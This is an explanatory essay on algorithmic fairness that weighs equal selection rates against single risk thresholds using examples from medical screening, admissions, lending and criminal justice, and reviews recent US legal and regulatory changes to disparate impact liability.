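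Interviewees said that they searched mainly to satisfy government examiners, and worried less about lawsuits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which conducts some of these examinations, has since removed disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lenders have therefore lost much of what they said was their main reason to search, though they can still be sued, because courts have consistently read the Act itself as covering disparate impact.

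## Models that count more than the immediate result of a decision

Requiring equal selection rates usually reduces immediate utility, but immediate utility leaves out the later effects of a decision, errors in the recorded outcomes, and any value the decision maker places on diversity. Counting these can make the loss larger or turn it into a gain.

### Screening for diabetes

A court and a defendant usually want different things, so a rule that reduces the court's utility may still benefit some defendants. Patients and planners in medical screening have much less conflict. The 2023 version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper, written with Gaebler, Nilforoshan and Shroff, uses diabetes screening to show the effect of requiring equal rates when patients and planners want the same thing.

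A blood test for diabetes takes time and money and causes some discomfort, but early treatment can prevent serious complications. As with detention, the best threshold is the cost of acting (the test) divided by the benefit (early treatment). The paper uses a threshold of 1.5%, which implies that early treatment is worth about 67 times as much as the test costs. The health service can test everyone who needs it, so testing one patient doesn't stop another from being tested. The risk estimates use age, body mass index and race, and come from a national health survey of about 15,000 American adults.

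| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Screened at a threshold of 1.5% | 81% | 69% |
| Threshold at which 75% are screened | 2.2% | 1% |

To screen 75% of both groups, the health service would have to stop testing Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.2% and start testing white patients with risks between 1% and 1.5%, which is about six people in every hundred in each group. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would lose a test whose expected benefit is a third more than its cost, and a white patient with a 1.2% risk would get a test whose expected benefit is a fifth less than its cost, so both would be worse off and nobody would gain.

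The health service could instead screen 81% of both groups, which would harm only white patients, or 69% of both, which would harm only Asian patients. Any common rate would give some patients the wrong decision. Nearly every loan applicant wants the loan, but a blood test benefits only people whose risk is high enough, so equal testing rates don't mean equal benefits.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also prove that this conflict is almost universal. If the groups' risk distributions were drawn at random, the best rule would satisfy exact parity with probability zero, because the slightest change in either distribution breaks the equality. The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, and the loss would be very small for two groups with very similar risks.

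Removing race from the model doesn't solve the problem either. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a model without race underestimates their risk. If it recommends screening at a predicted risk of 1.5%, Asian patients are screened at an actual risk of about 3% and white patients at about 1%. These thresholds are at least as far apart as the ones that equalise screening rates, so the model would probably screen a smaller share of Asian patients than of white patients, even though diabetes is more common among Asian patients.

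### College admissions and the Pareto frontier

Suppose a college has limited places, and every member of its admissions committee wants both a well-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group, but they weigh these goals differently. No single measure of utility then represents the committee. The committee can still reject any policy that is Pareto dominated, meaning that another feasible policy is at least as good by every member's standard and better by at least one. The remaining policies form the Pareto frontier, where more of one goal always means less of the other.

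Corbett-Davies and Goel simulated one million applicants to a college that admits a quarter of them. A third of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group that has had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers its members' preparation and test scores. The committee sees only race and test score, from which it estimates each applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The researchers then calculated which combinations of diversity and total preparation the committee could reach under each of five fairness definitions. For each definition, another policy would have produced a class that was both more diverse and better prepared.

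All five definitions are causal, which means that they refer to what would have happened under a different decision or if an applicant's race had been different. Three examples show how they work:

- **Counterfactual equalised odds** requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- **Counterfactual predictive parity** requires that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted.
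- **Path-specific fairness** requires that an applicant's chance of admission would stay the same if their race had affected their test score differently.

In the simulation, the only policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is a lottery. The definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over the test scores the applicant might have had in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if every chance in it is, so everyone in the other group must have the same chance as this applicant. The same reasoning then gives everyone in the first group that chance too. The argument assumes that an applicant with any given score could have had any score in the other group. If race lowered every score in the disadvantaged group by exactly ten points, the committee could satisfy the definition by setting that group's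 threshold ten points lower.

Statistical parity isn't one of the five definitions, and the general theorem behind the simulation doesn't cover it. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that the corresponding statement for parity is false, although they write more broadly in their abstract that definitions in both families they consider "typically" lead to dominated policies.

Every policy on the frontier admits the most promising applicants from each group, so with two groups the committee has two thresholds to set. Two thresholds can satisfy two conditions, such as filling exactly a quarter of the places and admitting both groups at equal rates. Counterfactual equalised odds replaces the equal-rates condition with two others. Together with the condition on places, that makes three, which two thresholds can satisfy only by coincidence.

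### When parity is on the frontier

A smaller, invented example shows the effect of parity. A college has 400 places and 800 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Applicants' chances of graduating are spread evenly from 20% to 100% in A and from 0% to 80% in B, the disadvantaged group.

| Policy | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chances of graduating | 300 | 100 | 330 |
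| Top quarter of each group | 200 | 200 | 320 |
| Larger preference for B | 100 | 300 | 290 |
| Lottery | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The lottery and the top-quarter policy both satisfy parity, but the lottery is dominated. The college would have a more diverse class and about 318 graduates if it admitted the best 190 applicants from A and the best 210 from B. No policy dominates the top-quarter policy. To admit more students from B, the college would have to replace people from A whose chances of graduating are just above 80% with people from B whose chances are just below 60%, so it would have fewer graduates.

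Whether parity reduces utility here depends on how much the committee values diversity. If it values only graduates, parity is a loss because it means ten fewer of them. But if it considers each extra student from B to be worth 0.2 of a graduate, the first policy is worth 330 + 20 = 350 and the top-quarter policy is worth 320 + 40 = 360, the most that any policy can achieve. Parity then raises utility by ten. The figure of 0.2 is the difference between the two thresholds, 80% and 60%, and a committee that valued diversity more or less would choose a different point on the frontier.

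Parity is on the frontier here because the policy that ignores diversity selects B at a lower rate than A. If it selected B at a higher rate, equalising the rates would reduce both diversity and the other goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel found a case like this in data from a hospital programme for patients with complex medical needs. The data are synthetic but closely resemble the hospital's real records. They assumed that the programme had room for 2% of about 50,000 patients and aimed to enrol people who would have high medical costs.

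| Rule | Enrolled patients who had high costs | Enrolled Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk of high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Equal enrolment rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients in these data were more likely to have high costs, so equal enrollment rates meant 92 fewer places for them. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern was reversed, and equal rates increased the number of Black patients enrolled. Even there, Corbett-Davies and Goel see no particular reason to choose equal rates over the other points on the frontier. That is a fair objection to choosing equal rates automatically, but it also applies to ignoring diversity altogether, which is another point on the frontier.

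### How loans change later credit scores

A loan also affects what happens to the borrower afterwards. Repaying it raises their credit score and defaulting lowers it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether equal lending rates would improve a disadvantaged group's average score. If ρ(x) is the probability that somebody with score x repays, a loan changes their score on average by

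Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for defaulting. The change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ(x) over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. The model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so a loan raises the expected score if the risk of default is below one in three. The lender in the first example stops lending at a risk of 20%. Between 20% and 33%, a loan is bad for the lender but good for the borrower's score. Above 33%, it is bad for both.

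With a single threshold, that lender approves 50% of group B. It can achieve parity by also approving the 200 members of B with a 30% risk.

| Approval rate in B | Lender's expected profit from B | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300,000 | +28.5 points |
| 70% | $200,000 | +30.0 points |
| 100% | −$250,000 | +18.8 points |

Parity at 70% immediately costs the lender $100,000 and later raises B's average score by another 1.5 points. Achieving parity by cutting A's approvals to 50% would have the same immediate cost, but it would add nothing to B's average gain and would reduce A's from 41.3 points to 30.8.

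The extra loans help B only because their risk is below a third. If those 200 people had a risk of one in three, the loans would leave B's average unchanged, and at 40% they would lower it by three points. A lender with two groups of equal size wouldn't make loans that risky, since it would lose less by cutting A's approvals. But if B had only 100 applicants, raising its approval rate would take 20 bad loans and cost $20,000, while cutting A's would still cost $100,000. This is why Liu and colleagues find that parity is most likely to harm a disadvantaged group when the group is small. The lender sets the common rate close to what suits the majority, even if this means lending to many people in the minority who are likely to default.

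An outcome curve plots a group's average change in score against its selection rate. The curve rises while the lender is adding borrowers who are likely to repay, reaches a peak, and then falls, possibly below zero. If the lender requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to benefit on average, as in this example, a lender without any constraint always stops at or before the peak. Parity then raises the disadvantaged group's selection rate. A small increase helps, but a larger one can take the group past the peak to a point where it is worse off than without the constraint, or where its average score falls.

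Liu and colleagues found both outcomes in a simulation that used 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, with repayment records for black and white borrowers. They set the black share of the population at 18%.

| Lender's loss on a default, relative to its profit on a repaid loan | Risk at which it stops lending | Effect of parity on black borrowers' average score |
|---|---|---|
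| 4 times | 20% | Falls |
| 10 times | 9% | Does not fall |

The stricter lender approves fewer people in both groups, so the common approval rate under parity is lower and fewer of the extra loans go to people who will probably default. With the less strict lender, a single threshold raised black borrowers' average score, and equal opportunity (equal approval rates among people who would repay) raised it by about the same amount. Neither parity nor equal opportunity is always better. Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can lead to less lending to a disadvantaged group than a single threshold would. Parity never does this when the single threshold approves that group at a lower rate than the other group.

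The scores and repayment records are real, but the 75-point gain and the 150-point penalty are assumptions. If the penalty were 75 points, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with a risk below 50%, and parity would do harm much less often. A refusal may also do more damage than the model assumes, for example if it stops somebody from buying a car they need for work. The average credit score is only a rough measure of whether people are better off.

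The model also covers only one round of decisions. Liu and colleagues cite a long-term result that is more favourable to parity. In Hu and Chen's labour market model, requiring equal hiring rates in temporary jobs leads to an equitable outcome in permanent ones. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* cites several later papers on repeated decisions, including one on whether people stay with a system that makes decisions about them and another on how fair decisions affect qualifications in the long run.

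A lender that can predict the later effects can improve them without parity. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could decide how much profit to give up, then raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as that budget allows. If the lender in the example gave up $100,000, it would make the same 200 loans that parity requires. A budget of $50,000 would cover 100 of them, but with $200,000 the lender would still make only 200, because further loans would lower B's scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies a similar idea to training. It uses records of how an existing model's decisions later affected people to search for the most accurate new model that satisfies limits on such effects.

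### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Liu and colleagues also found that parity helps in more cases when the lender underestimates a group's scores, because the lender would otherwise make too few loans to that group. Errors in the recorded outcomes can have the same effect.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines whether a fairness constraint can help a classifier make better decisions about real people when its training data are accurate for group A but not for group B. Some of B's members may be missing from the data or have the wrong label.

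Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and half of each group pass a test. Of those who pass, 90% are qualified, compared with 10% of those who fail. But biased managers recorded 60% of B's qualified people as unqualified. In the records, only 36% of the people in B who passed appear qualified, so the classifier that best fits the records rejects everyone in B.

| Rule | Accuracy in the records | True accuracy |
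|---|---|---|
| No constraint: accept A's passers and nobody from B | 85% | 70% |
| Equal opportunity: accept everyone who passed | 78% | 90% |

Equal opportunity here requires the classifier to accept the same share of qualified people from each group. This constraint appears to lower accuracy by seven points but actually raises it by 20. It works even though the records are biased, because the managers' mistakes were random among B's qualified people. The qualified people they recorded correctly are therefore a representative sample, and the share of them that a rule accepts is a good estimate of the share it accepts among all of B's qualified people.

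Blum and Stangl proved a result of this kind for equal opportunity, under simple conditions on the data and the amount of bias. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended it to any distribution of data and any class of models, provided that the most accurate classifier on the true data is fair and robust. This condition is demanding because it rules out any conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity in the true data. Statistical parity would choose the same rule in the hiring example, but only because half of each group really is qualified. If fewer of B's members were qualified, equal selection rates would make the employer accept some people who had failed the test or reject some who had passed.

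Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested similar ideas by simulation. They point out that researchers often blame biased labels for unfair classifiers and then use the same labels to measure accuracy. Nobody has the unbiased labels for real data, so they generated data with known true labels and corrupted some of them. In one test, on simulated data like the COMPAS records, the fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured on the biased labels but more accurate when measured on the true labels.

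The simulation assumes that the true labels are independent of group membership, which the paper calls the "we're all equal" assumption. This explains much of the result, because any difference between groups in the predictions must then be an error. It doesn't explain all of it, because a classifier that guesses at random also treats the groups equally. Wick and colleagues say their conclusions don't apply where the assumption is false.

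They also trained a classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average predictions, which they calculated on a large set of people without labels. Unlike the other fairness methods they tried, this one also worked under selection bias, where the training data are an unrepresentative sample of people. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examines these experiments, found that weighting some training records more heavily than others corrected selection bias but not label bias.

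### How much measurement error would make parity worthwhile

In the two-group detention example, parity reduces utility by 6% if the 20-point difference in recorded risk is real. If the difference is all measurement error, parity raises true utility from 0.04375 to 0.050 per defendant, a gain of 14%, although utility calculated from the court's data still falls by 6%.

The truth could also be in between. The next table gives the true utility for all 1,600 defendants, measured in crimes prevented minus the cost of detention. In the last column, the court knows the size of the error and subtracts it from B's risks before applying a single threshold.

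| Points by which the records overstate B's risk | Single threshold | Equal rates | Single threshold on corrected risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 160 | 170 |
| 5 | 145 | 140 | 146 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 125 |
| 15 | 95 | 100 | 106 |
| 20 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Parity leaves utility unchanged when half of the recorded difference is error. It reduces utility when the share is smaller and increases it when the share is larger. If the records understate B's risk, the true loss is larger than it appears.

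Correcting the risks is at least as good as parity in every row. Parity is therefore most useful to a court that has good reason to think the error is large but can't estimate it well enough to correct it. The gap between 80 and 90 in the last row arises because parity corrects who is detained but not how many. Under parity, the court detains the 800 people who are actually most dangerous, the same number as under the single threshold, but with accurate records it would detain only 600.

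### Evidence that would settle the question

Checking the court's risk scores against its own records can't reveal this kind of error. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend testing calibration, but the scores in the two-group example would pass, because the model has learned the errors in the same records the test uses.

The court needs a second measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on policing, such as victims' reports or offenders' own accounts, which researchers have compared with arrests for violent crime. In the hospital data, the patients' records contained a better measure. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose analysis Corbett-Davies and Goel reproduce, compared patients with the same predicted costs and found that the Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions. Costs understated how ill the Black patients were, probably because they had worse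 access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues proposed predicting health instead of costs, which deals with the error directly.

Even a perfect measure of health might be the wrong target for a hospital that wants to help people, because the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones the programme helps most. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated how much enrolment would improve each patient's health and found that this benefit had almost no correlation with the patient's number of chronic conditions.

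A second measure would show whether a recorded difference is real, but not whether it is just. If poverty and past discrimination have made members of B more likely to commit crimes, the difference in risk is unjust but real, and releasing more of B's high-risk defendants would still lead to more crime.

To learn about delayed effects, a decision maker needs outcomes for people it would normally turn away. A lender could approve a random sample of applicants just above its risk limit and compare their later credit scores with those of similar applicants it refused. In the lending example, applicants with a 30% risk gain only 7.5 points on average, but each borrower gains 75 or loses 150, so the lender would need about 750 such loans to be reasonably confident that the average change was above zero. At an expected loss of $500 each, these loans would cost about $375,000, nearly four times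 as much as parity. Courts can sometimes learn from past decisions instead, because judges differ in strictness and whether similar defendants are released or detained depends partly on chance.

No data can establish how much a college should value diversity. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest treating such choices as questions of public policy, and point to surveys of a diverse sample of Americans on how to balance competing goals when an algorithm allocates government benefits.

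## The legal and moral dispute over group-specific thresholds

A decision maker who accepts lower utility in exchange for equal selection rates still has to justify that choice to the people it affects. Many people would call it unfair to hold equally risky people to different standards because of their race, and in the United States it might well be unconstitutional. But a single threshold can also be unfair, depending on where the risk scores come from.

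### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate the problem with a court that detains white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. If two defendants both score 5, the court detains the white defendant and releases the black one. A single threshold applies the same standard to everyone, whatever their race, and also has the highest immediate utility.

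They don't claim that this settles the question, and call the best course of action "ultimately unclear". They also suggest ways to reduce the harm of wrongful detention while keeping a single threshold. A court could collect more data to make fewer mistakes, raise the threshold for everyone, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

These measures reduce the harm but don't necessarily narrow the gap in detention rates between groups. In the earlier two-group example, raising the single threshold from 50% to 60% cuts the number of harmless people in jail from 230 to 140 but leads to 110 more crimes. The gap in detention rates stays at 25 percentage points.

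### Strict scrutiny

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also expect that race-specific thresholds would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. A government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most racial classifications fail this test. Their 2017 paper's citation for the test is *Fisher v. University of Texas* (2016), in which the Supreme Court upheld a race-conscious admissions policy.

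The Court has since made the test harder to pass. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *SFFA* in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), quoting the Court's requirements that racial classifications "must be limited in time" and "have a logical end point". Remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination is one interest that can still justify such classifications.

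Equal detention rates would probably fail both requirements, because a general difference in arrest records is not a specific violation, and the thresholds would have to stay in place until the two groups' risks happened to match.

Strict scrutiny applies to governments, so it covers a court or a public university but not a private employer. Private employers face a more direct obstacle in Title VII. When Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into that law in 1991, it also banned employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race or sex. An employer therefore can't answer a disparate impact claim by setting group-specific thresholds on a test, and a hiring algorithm's score would probably count as a test score.

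Lenders have had slightly more freedom, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows special purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. But according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cited *SFFA* in its 2026 lending rule and warned that for-profit programmes with racial conditions may raise constitutional concerns.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

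*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a conflict between the two theories of discrimination. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. A group of firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment.

The Supreme Court ruled in their favor, holding that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides a statistical gap, the city needed evidence that the exam was not job-related or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with a smaller gap.

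The Court decided the case under Title VII and left open whether fear of a disparate impact claim could ever justify racial discrimination under the Constitution. Justice Scalia wrote in a separate opinion that the disparate impact doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales" and predicted that the Court would eventually have to confront its conflict with equal protection. The Court has not yet ruled on that conflict for Title VII.

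### Where the differences in risk come from

Opponents of a single threshold can reply that people's risks may already reflect an injustice. Suppose two defendants each have a 55% risk, but one has it partly because the state gave them a worse school and fewer chances of a job. If the state then jails that person for being risky, it adds to a harm it helped cause. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the related point that lending preferentially to minorities might make up for past under-investment and eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth.

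This argument is stronger for loans than for detention. A lender that relaxes its threshold mostly spends its own money, although borrowers who default suffer too. A court that equalises detention rates puts the burden on crime victims and on the extra white defendants it jails, who may have had no part in the injustice. Race is also an imprecise guide to who deserves the remedy, because a white defendant with an equally bad start in life would face the stricter threshold.

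A second reply is that treating equally risky people alike is only as fair as the measure of risk, which depends on what the decision maker chooses to predict. The hospital programme described earlier could have used one threshold for everybody and still underserved Black patients, because it predicted costs instead of health.

When the recorded outcome contains errors, holding everyone to a single standard can require separate thresholds. In the earlier example of biased policing, the records overstate the risk of everyone in group B by 20 percentage points. To detain people in both groups at a true risk of 50%, the court would have to set thresholds on the recorded scores of 50% for A and 70% for B. These thresholds treat equally dangerous people alike, but they are formally racial classifications and would probably trigger strict scrutiny.

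Leaving race out of a model can distort its risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that stable housing might predict reoffending less well for minorities than for white defendants. If so, a model that can't use race would overstate the risk of minority defendants who move often, because it would give housing the same weight for everyone. Adding race would in theory fix this, but it raises legal difficulties. Developers often drop attributes like housing stability instead, which leaves the model with less information about everybody.

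### A calibrated score that spares every white defendant

Missing information can make a single threshold discriminatory. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release all white defendants while appearing neutral. Black and white defendants both have a 20% average risk of reoffending, and the official detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. The official uses prior arrests and other records to give black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores those records for white defendants and scores them all at 20%.

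The table adds invented group sizes that fit these figures. It assumes that true risks are spread the same way among white defendants as among black defendants.

| Risk score | Black defendants | White defendants, records ignored | White defendants, records used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 20% | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 40% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| **Detained** | **200** | **0** | **200** |

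The official's scores are calibrated, because one in five people with a score of 20% reoffends in both groups. Yet 200 black defendants go to jail, while 200 white defendants with the same true risk go free. With these group sizes, 80% of black defendants and 100% of white defendants are released, so the scheme also barely passes the four-fifths rule.

An auditor who has only the scores and outcomes can't detect the trick. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a general method, which is to add random noise to the favoured group's risk scores and then fit a new model that predicts reoffending from the noisy scores. The new predictions bunch around the group's average but remain calibrated, so they look exactly like those of a model built in good faith on poor data.

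The scheme doesn't contradict the theorem that a single threshold has the highest immediate utility, because the theorem applies only to risk estimates that use every visible attribute. If one detention does as much harm as 0.3 crimes, the official's rule has the same net benefit as preventing 20 crimes. Using the records for everyone would raise that to 40.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare the scheme to redlining, in which lenders refused creditworthy minorities because of their neighbourhood. Those lenders ignored information about the people they wanted to refuse, whereas the official ignores information about the people he wants to release. Coarse scores help a group whose average risk is below the threshold and hurt a group whose average is above it. If the lender in the first example gave everyone in group B the group's average risk of 25%, it would refuse all 1,000 of them, including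 750 who would repay, and give up $300,000 in expected profit.

In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that any organisation had done this on purpose, but carelessness can have the same effect. Their model ranked Broward County's defendants slightly more accurately than COMPAS did, which suggests that COMPAS did not use some useful information. They recommend inspecting the algorithm as well as its decisions.

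### Changing the model instead of the thresholds

A developer can also narrow a gap by changing the model before anyone uses it. The legal scholars Pauline Kim and Deborah Hellman have argued that taking race into account while building a model is not necessarily unlawful disparate treatment. *Ricci* offers some support. New Haven discarded the results of its firefighters' exam after seeing who had passed, but the majority wrote that Title VII still lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

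When the lender chooses between two equally profitable models that make their mistakes in different groups, it can pick the one with the smaller gap and still apply the same model and threshold to everyone. Some good applicants from A then lose loans they would have received under the other model, but they had no special claim to a model whose mistakes affected other people instead.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view. It argues that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance, because they harm the group that is "balanced down". It relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. That refusal left in place an appeals court decision upholding a selective high school's race-neutral admissions policy, so the Office's position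 is not settled law.

The Office also accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity can be evidence of discrimination. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an employer that learns of such an alternative would take one legal risk by rejecting it and another by adopting it to reduce the disparity.

Group-blind training under a disparate-impact constraint can reward proxies such as long hair, so it may be more open to a claim of intentional discrimination than a choice between two existing models. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel writes that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral attribute because it expects that attribute to correlate with a protected one. Although the training algorithm selects the proxies, the developer who imposed the constraint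 has that expectation.

### What federal agencies have changed

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order also directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*.

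Agencies began with their regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Justice Department (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules in December 2025, and the Department of Commerce (2026) followed in April. The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change effective 11 June, and the Education Department (2026) published its version on 24 July. The Department of Health and Human Services acted the same day, without first inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

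These changes have more effect than most because only the agencies could enforce the Title VI disparate impact rules after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) barred private individuals from suing under them. The Justice Department's rule may also have come closer than any other federal disparate impact law to covering pretrial risk scores, since it applied to state and local bodies that receive the department's grants.

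In employment, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 would keep the three-step test but make it much easier for employers to pass. An employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. A plaintiff's alternative would have to work equally well after accounting for cost, and the employer would win if it was reasonably debatable whether the alternative did. Few of the less discriminatory models in the earlier experiments would clearly meet this standard.

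In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2021 to 2025, rejects the opinion's reasoning. She points out that the law forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects every racial group, so it doesn't force employers to favour anyone. She also objects to the Office's use of *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited claims under the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. That case was about drawing electoral districts by race, not neutral hiring standards.

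Burrows is right about what the statute requires, but employers may still respond to it by watching their racial totals. An employer that fears an expensive lawsuit might find it cheaper to close a gap than to prove its test is justified. In its 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act, the Court warned that disparate impact liability without adequate safeguards could lead to quotas.

The EEOC has started to withdraw its guidance. On 30 June it rescinded documents on voluntary affirmative action (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026), and in October it voted to drop its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal history (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). By October it had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the decades-old guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw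 Disparate Impact Guidance*), but those guidelines remain in place while the proposal is under review.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces credit law against some lenders, announced on 7 August that it would no longer bring any disparate impact claims. It still intends to pursue cases of intentional discrimination. In its statement, the agency criticised the statistics used in disparate impact cases as well as the legal theory, and listed the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test among its "suspect methodologies".

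### What remains in force

None of these measures changes a statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims. The table shows the federal position in late 2026.

| Area | Federal statute | Does it cover disparate impact? | Can individuals sue for it? |
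|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Yes, in the text since 1991 | Yes |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes, by a 2015 Supreme Court decision | Yes |
| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed; the Supreme Court has not ruled | Uncertain |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | Only through agency rules, which several agencies have repealed | No, since 2001 |

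The uncertainty about credit comes from the wording of the Act. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Act bans only intentional discrimination, because it lacks phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court has relied on to find disparate impact liability in other statutes. In 2018 the Office informally advised that it was reasonable to read the Act as covering disparate impact too. Some lower courts have accepted or assumed that reading, and a judge doesn't have to follow the Office's new one.

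A right to sue is less useful without an agency's help, because a rejected applicant rarely knows who the other applicants were or how the model scored them, while a regulator can demand those records. Losing the four-fifths rule would probably matter less in court, where judges already prefer tests of statistical significance.

State law is the other main source of claims. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They write that federal agencies "cannot rewrite laws passed by Congress" and that they will keep enforcing their own laws against unjustified disparate impact. National lenders and employers therefore still have reason to measure their selection rates. But the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states, so if the Supreme Court adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's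 constitutional argument, state disparate impact laws would be open to the same challenge.
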